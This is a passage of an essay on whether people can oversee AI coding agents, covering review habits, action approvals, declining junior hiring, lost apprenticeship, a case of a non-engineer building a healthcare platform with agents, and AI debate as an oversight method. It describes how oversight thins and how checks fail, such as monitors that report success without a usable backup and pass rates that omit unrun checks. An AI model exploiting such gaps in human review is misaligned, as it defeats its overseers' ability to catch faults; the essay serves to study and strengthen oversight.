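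Some developers gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. This helps to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Reviewers also use AI to understand the changes they are reviewing, as 79 percent of developers did in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). This may well improve their reviews. One developer in the Microsoft study had an agent draw diagrams of large changes, which made it easier to check that all the main components were there and properly connected. But a reviewer who can't judge the AI's explanation still has to trust an AI's output.

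### What Anthropic's staff noticed

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude, the company's AI model, in 59 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. Many described a shift from writing code to managing agents, and one estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70 percent of the job.

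The company's logs suggest that people were also stepping in less often. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions its coding agent took without human input in the average session rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The best models the staff had at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since replaced both with much more capable ones, so the figures for delegation are probably out of date.

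Some of the staff feared that their skills were fading. One said that people who debug by hand read a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant to the fault, but learn how the whole system works by doing so. Claude goes straight to the fault, so they miss that learning. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them instantly in conversation, but now had to ask the AI. Both described knowledge of particular systems and tools that they had never gained, rather than a general skill they had lost.

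One employee didn't much mind becoming worse at doing the work alone, but was troubled by the "paradox of supervision", worrying that they might no longer be able to use AI safely for work that mattered. A senior engineer felt fairly secure because they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like. They had learned this by programming "the hard way", and thought they would worry more if they were starting out now.

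Other employees saw no problem, for different reasons. One said the AI still made them think carefully and helped them learn new approaches. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code. A third admitted to "for sure atrophying" but expected the skills to return if needed. That may be true, though the accountants took about two years to recover theirs.

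One engineer rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that people will go back to writing code as they did before AI. But a person who never writes code again may still have to judge whether an agent's code is safe.

The survey can't show which of these people were right, because nobody tested their skills. The answers weren't anonymous, the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Anthropic didn't report how many respondents held each view. In a much smaller survey, *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) found that 12 of 21 engineers were concerned about losing their understanding of their own codebase, and 13 about subtle bugs getting through review. Nearly all of them had at least eight years' programming experience, so these concerns aren't limited to beginners.

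### Do people who know more check better?

A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might suggest. Only someone experienced would have recognised the danger. Most experts could probably tell a similar story, but they can't report the mistakes they missed.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) offer more systematic evidence in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. They watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. The developers kept agents under close control. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Of the 99 surveyed, 65 named their own expertise as critical to using agents well.

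What the developers checked depended on how well they knew the work. Nine were doing something within their expertise and let the agent write the code, and they carefully reviewed every change it made. Three others were on unfamiliar ground. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched what the program did, refused to let the agent install certain packages, or used a debugger to track down faults. (The last of the 13 wrote the code himself.)

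All of these people were experienced programmers, so general experience doesn't explain the difference. Knowledge of the particular work might explain it, but so might the stakes, since five of the nine were working on software for real use and none of the three were. The unfamiliar tasks also mostly involved things a user sees on a screen, which people can check quite well by looking. Huang and colleagues had no beginners to compare with and didn't count missed errors, so their study shows how experts try to stay in control but doesn't measure how well they succeed.

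*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ahmed Fawzy, Amjed Tahir and Kelly Blincoe for a more direct claim, that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers. That fits the zic-zac-zoe experiment, in which students with more programming skill understood their agent's code better. The third link in the chain, from competence to oversight, therefore seems to hold, but how much competence helps is far less certain. To measure this, researchers could give experts and beginners the same agent-written changes with planted errors and make sure that both groups spend the same amount of time reading them. Otherwise, experts might catch more errors only because they spend longer reading.

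People with more experience using an agent, as opposed to doing the work itself, also oversee it differently. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic analysis, reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. But experienced users were also more likely to approve every action automatically, which new users did in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026).

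Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, and it may be a better use of attention. But people who turn approvals off can no longer stop a bad step by refusing it, so they have to interrupt. The interruption rate would rise even if their judgement hadn't improved. The data also don't show whether the interruptions were justified, or how many mistakes occurred in the 91 percent of turns that weren't interrupted.

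### Careful with code, careless with commands

An agent can do harm that never shows up in its code. While adding the refund feature, it might ask permission to run a command that deletes old files, or to read a file containing passwords. Even a perfect review of the code afterward would not reveal either action.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review agents' code and approve agents' actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

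Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or risky practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported looking less closely than others at six of the seven types of action.

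Developers who approve actions freely may know of more incidents because they have seen more go wrong, so the survey doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. Approving a familiar command without studying it can also be sensible, especially if the agent is working in an isolated copy of the system. The survey also relied on people's own descriptions of their habits. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an expert who reviews code well is overseeing the agent well.

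Developers' habits may matter more than the task in determining how much autonomy they give agents. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from writing documentation to security work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2 percent. Developers gave agents less autonomy with security than with documentation, but the gap was smaller than one would hope, and small compared with the gap between trusting and cautious developers.

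Some weak oversight stems mostly from lack of time, rather than from habit or lack of knowledge. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with other people's output agreed slightly more. About seven in ten said that reading code line by line couldn't keep pace with what agents produce. More expertise would help these developers only if it made them faster or helped them choose which lines to read.

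### Twice the code, no more reversals

In a study of one software company, He and colleagues checked whether the company was undoing more bad changes, as might be expected if oversight were getting worse. The chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the program. The company reached its target, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

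Meanwhile, human review became much thinner.

| Measure | Earlier level | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, because the company also had more people writing code. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end. The number that got a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that didn't rose from about 61 to 245. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment doubled. Having twice as much to review apparently didn't give reviewers twice as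 much practice at finding things to comment on.

Other organisations show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per line on code changes made with AI as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on changes with no detectable AI use. Since comments fell on both, reviewers may simply have had less time, though some of the changes with no detectable AI use probably contained unlabelled AI-written code.

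The steady reversal rate is real evidence against the worry. Human scrutiny fell sharply, and the most obvious sign of trouble didn't appear. But a change gets reversed only if it is faulty, somebody notices, and that person decides to undo it instead of patching it. The reversal rate r is therefore roughly:

r = e × d × u

Here e is the share of changes with a serious fault, d is the share of those faults that people notice, and u is the share of noticed faults that they fix by undoing the change. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, and 5 percent are faulty. People notice 80 percent of the faults and undo half of those changes. The reversal rate is 2 percent, and 10 faults go unnoticed. A year later the company makes 2,000 changes, and 10 percent are faulty. People now notice only 40 percent of the faults and still undo half of those changes. The reversal rate is still 2 percent, but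 120 faults go unnoticed. As this invented example shows, worse oversight can itself keep the reversal rate down.

He and colleagues also looked at bug fixes. These grew 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests overall, which grew 1.8-fold on the same estimate. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. More reassuringly, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature.

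Neither measure would detect slow damage, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or code so tangled that next year's features take twice as long to build. A burst of new changes also lowers the reversal rate for a while, because their faults take time to find. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which is about as much as their data can support.

Even that modest conclusion casts doubt on the view that people must read everything an agent writes. The agents may have written good code, or the AI reviewers may have caught what the human ones missed. Either would make the fourth link, from weaker oversight to real harm, less certain. But the study provides little evidence about what happens when the overseers know less. Most of these developers presumably learned to program before agents existed, and the company had pursued its target for only ten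 months. Like Bainbridge's first generation of plant operators, they could still draw on skills they had gained by doing the work by hand.

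## How do beginners gain expertise when AI does beginners' work?

Experienced developers can check an agent's code with skills they gained before agents existed. New developers need another way to gain those skills if agents do the simple work that beginners used to practise on.

### Learning on the easy cases

Suppose a client wants to buy a shopping centre with sixty tenants. A junior lawyer reads all the leases and lists anything that could cost the buyer money. The first few leases take hours each, and a senior lawyer makes many corrections to the junior's work. By the fortieth, the junior knows what an ordinary lease looks like and quickly notices one that lets the tenant leave if the supermarket next door closes.

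Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, argues that beginners gain tacit knowledge, which experts can't fully write down, mainly by working beside someone who has it. Ide cites research at a large American company, where younger software engineers got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues and later wrote better code.

The qualities that make a task suitable for a beginner also make it suitable for an agent. Leases, for example, are numerous and follow a pattern, a senior lawyer can check the notes on one fairly quickly, and a small mistake rarely ruins the deal. Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026), a column on law firm management, argues that juniors used to earn trust by reviewing leases and writing first drafts of research memos, and that this practice is now disappearing.

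Some beginners' work teaches very little. A junior who copies sixty tenants' names into a spreadsheet learns almost nothing about property law, so an agent can take over that task without harming the junior's training.

### Surgery without a second pair of hands

Robotic surgery deprived surgical trainees of much of their practice, even though the robot did none of the work by itself. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), the management researcher Matt Beane compared robotic with traditional surgery over two years. In a plain-language account of the research, Beane (2018) describes watching hundreds of operations at five hospitals and interviewing surgeons and trainees at 13 others.

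In open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so a trainee holds back tissue, clears away blood and closes the wound, and takes on harder parts as they earn the surgeon's trust. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and controls the camera and instruments alone. The trainee may attach the robot and change its instruments, but then mostly watches. To let the trainee operate, the surgeon has to give up the controls, which usually makes the operation slower.

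Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice" this way. At that rate, a trainee who would get four hours of practice in open surgery gets 12 to 24 minutes.

The same thing could happen in a law firm. A senior lawyer with an agent can review sixty leases without a junior's help, so letting a junior read them becomes a favour that takes up the senior's time.

A few trainees became good at robotic surgery anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed with videos and simulators when they were supposed to be learning hands-on. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although the rules called for more. In *Operating in the shadows*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, Beane writes that people in hospitals tolerated these practices because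 they got results.

Surgeons prefer to give the controls to someone who can already use them, so trainees who had practised unofficially got more time at the console and the others got less. The profession ended up with narrow specialists and too few competent robotic surgeons to meet demand. Patients presumably also bore some risk when trainees operated without enough supervision, but Beane didn't measure that risk in his fieldwork.

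The thesis also shows why hospitals need highly skilled staff. Some surgical teams occasionally had to use a badly maintained, unreliable robot, but their patients did as well as others because the staff made up for its faults.

Hospitals can replace some of the lost practice. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that its surgical residents now get practice time at the robot's console, and one resident called this practice "low stakes". But somebody has to organise and pay for these sessions, whereas residents got practice in open surgery because the surgeon needed another pair of hands.

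### When AI does the teaching

AI can also pass on skill. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. According to Tsipursky, workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained the most.

When the assistant had outages, people who had used it kept part of their improvement. Less experienced workers had also started to communicate more like the company's stronger performers. They seem to have learned from the assistant some of what a beginner would otherwise learn by sitting next to a good colleague.

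This is encouraging, but it comes from one type of work at one company. An outage is also a less reliable test than a planned test months later, and the study measured how well people served customers, not whether they could recognise a bad suggestion.

In Bastani and colleagues' trial with high-school students, an unrestricted chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17 percent. A third group used an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem instead of giving them the solution. Their practice scores were 127 percent higher than those of students without AI, but the two groups did about equally well on the exam, so the tutor avoided the chatbot's harm without measurably improving unaided skill.

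Tsipursky suggests that the support workers and the chatbot users had different results because they used the AI's help differently. A support worker can revise the suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and use the lesson in the next conversation. A student who copies a solution skips the reasoning that the exercise was supposed to teach. Shen and Tamkin give a similar explanation for their engineers' results, that people who ran into fewer errors had less practice at finding them. No one has tested this by randomly assigning support workers or students to use the same tool in different ways.

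How much beginners learn from AI's help probably also depends on whether they can reuse it. A worker who copies a sentence that calms an angry customer has learned something useful, because it will often calm another, but copying the answer to one equation doesn't help with the next. Much of an overseer's work is more like the equation, because a liability clause that suits one client may be wrong for another.

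Simple cases are therefore most likely to build skill when beginners have to judge each one before seeing the answer, find out whether they were right, and soon try a similar case. The junior lawyer with sixty leases gets all three. If an agent reads the leases first and the junior only approves its list, the junior loses most of this practice even though the number of cases is the same.

Beginners often can't tell which cases they need to do themselves. *AI as Teammate* cites a study of 157 first-year medical students who examined virtual patients, in which at least 95 percent overestimated how well they had done. In an experiment it also describes, misleading explanations from an AI made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did, and the students' confidence no longer matched their accuracy. The paper uses the term "mis-skilling" for learning something false that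 feels like real learning. For oversight, this could be worse than never-skilling, or not learning the skill at all, because a person who knows they don't understand a contract may ask for help, while a person with false confidence will approve it.

### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Even the best AI tutor is little help to someone who can't get a job using what they learn. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by "exposure", or how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

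Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. The researchers say that young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

This gap came from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals of young people. Fewer left their jobs than before, in both exposed and other occupations, but hiring fell further in the exposed ones. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

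Other differences between the occupations could explain some of the gap. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, again for ages 22 to 25.

| What the comparison allows for | How far employment growth in exposed occupations lagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
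| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Education is the most serious problem in interpreting these estimates. If the job market for graduates got worse for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller estimates, which control for education, are closer to the truth. But AI may be especially good at what people learn at university, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

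The exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, and some of the later decline only reversed that boom. But by November 2022 they were back to about where they had been before it, and have since fallen about 17 points further.

A national census survey shows a gap of only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, small enough to be chance, while the payroll records show 13. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 21 and 23 points. Many of the people likely to oversee agents work in these industries, so the payroll results may be a better guide to them than to the whole economy.

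In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) also found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent drop in junior hiring for office jobs. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. Some of these firms may have hired fewer young people simply because fewer of their staff left.

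In November 2026, however, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general weakness in the job market.

Researchers in all three countries found weaker hiring of young people, but they disagree about how much of it is due to AI. A decline caused by a weak economy should reverse when the economy recovers, while one caused by AI could grow as agents improve. Either way, graduates who aren't hired miss the practice they need to become experts.

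### A shortage that arrives late

A fall in junior hiring can leave a profession short of overseers even if its current experts lose no skill. A hypothetical profession hires 100 beginners a year. Half of them leave, and the other half become experts after ten years and work for another twenty. The profession therefore has 1,000 experts, and each year 50 retire and 50 new ones replace them.

Now suppose firms start hiring only 80 beginners a year. For ten years the number of experts doesn't change, because the people who become experts in that time have already started. After that, 40 people become experts each year while 50 experts retire. The profession has 900 experts after 20 years and 800 after 30.

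If firms notice the problem in year ten, when the decline begins, and immediately go back to hiring 100, the number still falls to 900 by year 20. It returns to 1,000 only in year 40, when the last of the small groups retires. The plants Bainbridge described faced a similar delay, since they could run safely until the operators who had once controlled them by hand retired.

The example assumes the profession will keep needing 1,000 experts. Better agents may need fewer overseers, experts may delay retirement, and firms short of experts may persuade more beginners to stay. Each beginner might also get more attention if there are fewer of them. None of these changes is guaranteed, but a 20 percent fall in hiring won't necessarily produce a 20 percent shortage.

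IMD reports that IBM plans to triple its graduate hiring in 2026 because it fears that hiring fewer juniors now would leave it short of experienced managers within a few years. Two Microsoft executives, quoted on the blog emptysqua.re, say firms have the opposite incentive, to "Hire seniors, automate juniors", and warn that the profession will run out of experienced engineers if every firm does this.

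### Why firms may train too few people

Even if firms will need experts later, they may not train enough people now, because a competitor can hire a person once a firm has paid for their basic training. Luis Garicano explains this well-known argument, which comes from the economist Gary Becker, in an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek's Chinese edition that appears on the website of HKU's Centre for AI, Management and Organization. For example, the engineers who sat near experienced colleagues learned more, and other companies were then more likely to hire them away.

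Juniors at professional firms have traditionally paid for their training with their work. A junior lawyer works long hours on dull tasks for less than that work might otherwise earn, and in return learns to be a lawyer. If an agent can do those tasks cheaply, the junior has less to offer in exchange for training.

Training may remain worthwhile for both beginners and the experts who teach them if expertise stays valuable enough. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, find that this depends on how much more a fully trained person produces than a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If an expert lawyer produces ten times as much as that novice, both sides can still gain from training, but they have much less to gain if the AI is nearly as good as the expert.

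Ide's model shows how a society can lose expertise even if every beginner keeps a job. In the model, people live for two periods, first as beginners and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and each beginner works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Every project needs a fixed amount of routine work, which beginners and machines share. Beginners have no savings and can't borrow against their future earnings, because skill can't serve as collateral. Wages can't fall below zero.

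Ide illustrates the model with an example in which each project needs 1.7 novices. There are as many novices as experts, so only the most skilled 59 percent of experts (1 divided by 1.7) take on novices. The least skilled experts train nobody, so each generation is more skilled than the last, and output grows by 30 percent per period.

Then machines take over some of the novices' tasks, and each project needs only 1.2 novices. The best experts now train fewer novices, and the remaining novices go to experts who would previously have trained nobody, so 83 percent of experts now train novices. Every novice still gets a job and hands-on practice, but the average mentor is worse, and growth falls to about 10 percent per period.

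Output jumps at first because the machines do the routine tasks twice as well as novices and because more experts are producing. The slower growth gradually cancels this gain. The table applies Ide's formula to the example, in which a period is about ten years.

| Periods after the change | Output, compared with no further automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
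| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

If income counts for 4 percent less with each year of delay, total income over time is about 18 percent lower than without the change, even if the machines cost nothing.

The experts automate anyway because they don't receive the full value of the training they give. Novices would pay the best experts to keep those places, but in the model they already work for nothing and have no other way to pay. The loss therefore comes from novices' inability to buy training that would be worth more to them than it costs, and doesn't depend on competitors poaching trained staff, as in Becker's account.

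This result depends on the assumptions. If machines also save experts enough time, the best experts may take on more projects and train more people. A partner who needs half as many juniors per deal but handles three times as many deals would need 50 percent more juniors in total. Ide accepts that growth could then rise, but thinks the evidence on AI so far points more towards firms replacing juniors. New technology that creates tasks for novices would also raise growth.

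Also, novices in the basic model can learn only from their mentors, whereas the customer-support workers apparently learned something from software. If AI can teach tacit knowledge well, losing a place with the best expert matters less.

Some evidence suggests that a beginner's first job has lasting effects. Ide cites Paul Oyer's finding that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. But nobody has yet tracked where the juniors displaced by AI go, though there are scattered reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Employment figures can't fill this gap, because a junior who reads leases with an excellent lawyer counts the same as one who approves an agent's summaries for a mediocre lawyer.

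## Can people oversee work they could not do themselves?

A shortage of people who can draft contracts or write programs matters for oversight only if overseers need those skills. Many people think overseers don't. The head of a hospital may be an accountant who has never treated a patient. Most programmers can't write machine code, the numerical instructions a processor carries out, yet they produce working software. And people can often judge a result they couldn't have produced, as when a diner who can't cook sends back a badly cooked meal.

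The objection gets stronger as agents improve. If overseers had to be able to do the work themselves, nobody could oversee an agent that solves problems no human can solve. Nobody could run an airline either, since no one can do every job in it. On this view, people who supervise agents should learn to set goals, weigh evidence and decide what to trust, rather than spend years on skills the agents already have.

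### Bosses who know the work

If knowing the work helps managers oversee it, organisations run by experts should do better than others. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, looked up who ran the 100 American hospitals that a well-known magazine ranked highest in each of three specialties. Hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher than the others on a 100-point quality scale, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Doctors also ran 16 of the 21 hospitals that the magazine rated best overall.

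The best hospitals may prefer to hire doctors to run them, as Goodall acknowledges. The ranking also relies partly on a survey of doctors about hospitals' reputations. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) instead used patients' ratings and safety grades, each for about 1,800 hospitals. After adjusting for factors such as size and region, it found no significant link with having a doctor in charge, but its estimates were imprecise. The odds of a better score on patients' willingness to recommend the hospital could have been anywhere from 2 percent lower to 93 percent higher under a doctor.

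*Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* (Mohmad, Lee and Bakit, 2024) reviewed eight studies of this question. Four found better performance under leaders with medical training, one found better performance under leaders without it, and three found mixed results or no difference. The study that favoured leaders without medical training ranked hospitals by their presence on the web, which is a poor measure of their care. All eight compared hospitals at a single point in time, so none can show that the leader's background caused any difference in performance.

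A chief executive doesn't check scans or operations, so a direct boss is a better comparison for someone who oversees an agent. Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being*, found that a boss's technical competence predicted workers' job satisfaction better than anything else they measured. Workers who stayed in the same job also became more satisfied when their boss's competence rose. One of the measures was whether the boss could do the worker's job if necessary, according to Cass Business School's *Job satisfaction affected by boss competency*. Goodall suggests in City AM that competent bosses know how to assess the work, which would support the worry about agents. But the study measured workers' satisfaction, not how many of their mistakes the boss caught.

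Even clear evidence that accountants run hospitals well wouldn't settle whether people can oversee AI agents doing work they could not do themselves, because a hospital is full of people who can judge medical work. A surgeon who operates badly does so in front of nurses and an anaesthetist, and may lose their licence or face a lawsuit. A manager without medical training relies on these colleagues, and on licensing bodies and courts. An agent has no licence or career to lose, although a court may hold the firm that uses it responsible. Its record may also stop being a good guide to its future work when the developer replaces the underlying model.

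Some of the skill of managing people carries over to agents. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) reports a large laboratory experiment in which people who led AI agents well also tended to improve the performance of human teams. Good leaders of both asked more questions and had more back-and-forth conversation. Asking questions helps an overseer find out what an agent has assumed, but the overseer still has to recognise a bad answer.

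### Why an agent isn't a compiler

A compiler is a program that translates human-readable code into machine code. Programmers once wrote much of their machine code by hand, but after the programming language FORTRAN appeared in the 1950s, they increasingly left this to compilers and stopped checking every instruction. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes what replaced those checks. Researchers proved mathematically that some compilers translate correctly, wrote standard sets of test programs, and later ran randomly generated programs to expose faults.

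Several engineers at Anthropic compared coding agents to this earlier change. One was glad to have learned the low-level operations but didn't miss doing them. Another pointed out that the change had left most engineers without an in-depth understanding of how a program uses memory.

Programmers could give up machine code because compilers follow a specification. If a programmer writes that pay equals hours multiplied by rate, the language defines what that line means, and every correct compiler produces instructions that multiply the two numbers. An expert can check the translation without asking the programmer what they wanted.

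An agent usually starts from a request that leaves many decisions open. If a clinic asks for a page where staff can swap shifts, the agent has to decide whether a manager must approve each swap, whether a swap can push someone into overtime, and what happens when two people claim the same shift. The code might implement all these decisions perfectly and still be wrong for the clinic.

Compilers also have many users. If thousands of firms use the same compiler, one will probably run into a fault before most of the others do, and a specialist who still knows machine code can fix it for everyone. Perhaps only one clinic uses the agent's page for swapping shifts, so nobody else is likely to find its faults first.

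### When checking is easy

People can easily check some results that they couldn't have produced. If a mathematical proof is written in a suitable formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People could then rely on the proof even if it were thousands of pages long and no one could understand it.

People who rely on a proof they can't follow still need to make sure it proves the right thing. Suppose a firm wants proof that its sorting program works, and it defines this as "the output is always in order". A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The firm should also have required the output to contain every item in the input. To notice this, a person has to understand what sorting is for, but doesn't have to follow the proof.

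No program can check a lawyer's advice to settle a claim for €200,000 the way a proof checker checks a mathematical proof. If the client settles, nobody finds out what a court would have awarded. If the client goes to court and loses, that may still have been the right decision, because a claim with a 70 percent chance of success fails three times in ten. The client can only judge the reasons for the advice, which takes much of the knowledge needed to give it. Software design falls between the two, because tests can show that a program works today but not how hard it will be to add features nobody has asked for yet.

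Engineers at Anthropic preferred to delegate tasks that were much easier to check than to do, and they kept most of the design work for themselves. Some also delegated unfamiliar tasks that they thought were simple. This is risky because a person who doesn't know the work may misjudge how simple it is.

AI has also been improving fastest at work that is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on tasks that a computer can mark. Overseers therefore need the least expertise for some of the work at which agents are improving fastest. The danger is that a firm will see an agent do this work very well and then give it work that is harder to check, such as legal strategy.

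### A healthcare platform without an engineer

Ferris and Bonilla studied a person who had to oversee coding agents without reading their code. She operates a healthcare platform in the United States, had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built the platform alone. She built it with the agents, and it now supports a practice's note-taking, scheduling and payroll. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

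The coding agent began each session by reading a rulebook of lessons from earlier work. The operator described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan, and the agent then wrote the code. The change had to pass the project's tests and a review by a second agent that hadn't seen the first one's conversation. The operator then tried it on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. The coding agents had no access to the live platform's data, so they couldn't delete or leak it while they worked. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question and compared their answers.

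She told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The project's method for checking a test was to recreate the fault the test was supposed to catch and confirm that the test failed. When she confirmed a new fault, she had the agent fix it, look for similar ones elsewhere and record any lesson for later sessions.

Ferris and Bonilla compared her collection of checks with three public lists of common security weaknesses and the American rules on protecting health data. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, although nobody had consulted these sources when creating the checks. This is impressive for someone without training, but having a check for a weakness doesn't prove that the platform is free of it. The agents may also have learned about the lists in training.

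Several of the checks failed in ways that made the platform look safer than it was.

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Backup monitors | They confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed |
| An audit | It stopped running and reported no failure |
| A report on the share of checks passed | It left out checks that had produced no result |
| A monitor that could make repairs | It mistook a long task for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform |

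The third failure, which is easy to overlook, is that a pass rate can leave out checks that didn't run. Suppose a platform has 100 checks, 20 don't run, and 76 of the other 80 pass. The report shows a pass rate of 95 percent, although only 76 of the 100 checks passed.

The operator could see for herself whether a scheduling page worked, but she had to depend on software to check whether a backup would restore the clinic's records. An experienced engineer would probably have restored a backup as a test early on, because untested backups are a familiar risk. Knowing to run that test is technical knowledge, even though the engineer wouldn't have had to write any code.

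The case shows that a person can direct the building of working software without being able to read its code, and can find some of the weaknesses in her own oversight. But the operator found several of these only after a check had failed. Ferris and Bonilla had no similar platform built by engineers to compare with hers, and their records can't reveal faults that nobody has found. The operator was also describing a system she had created, which may have made her account too favourable.

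### Borrowing judgement from other AI

The operator used reviewing agents to make up for what she didn't know. They came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of mistakes it did. In an invented example, an agent makes serious mistakes in 100 of 1,000 changes. A reviewer that misses a fifth of those 100 lets 20 through, but one that shares many of the agent's misunderstandings might miss 70.

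Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a more elaborate way to use AI against AI. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Suppose one model argues that a contract protects the buyer against late delivery, and the other points out that clause 14 cancels the protection in clause 6. The judge can then settle the question by reading those two clauses instead of searching a 60-page contract for the problem.

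In early studies, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but without that advantage it often did no better than asking the judge directly. In 2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reported that debate made people 6.9 percent more accurate at judging claims about COVID-19. A single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, made them slightly less accurate.

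*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, and about half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each made three arguments of up to 100 words.

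| What people saw or did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Heard one adviser argue for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, with answers combined in a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

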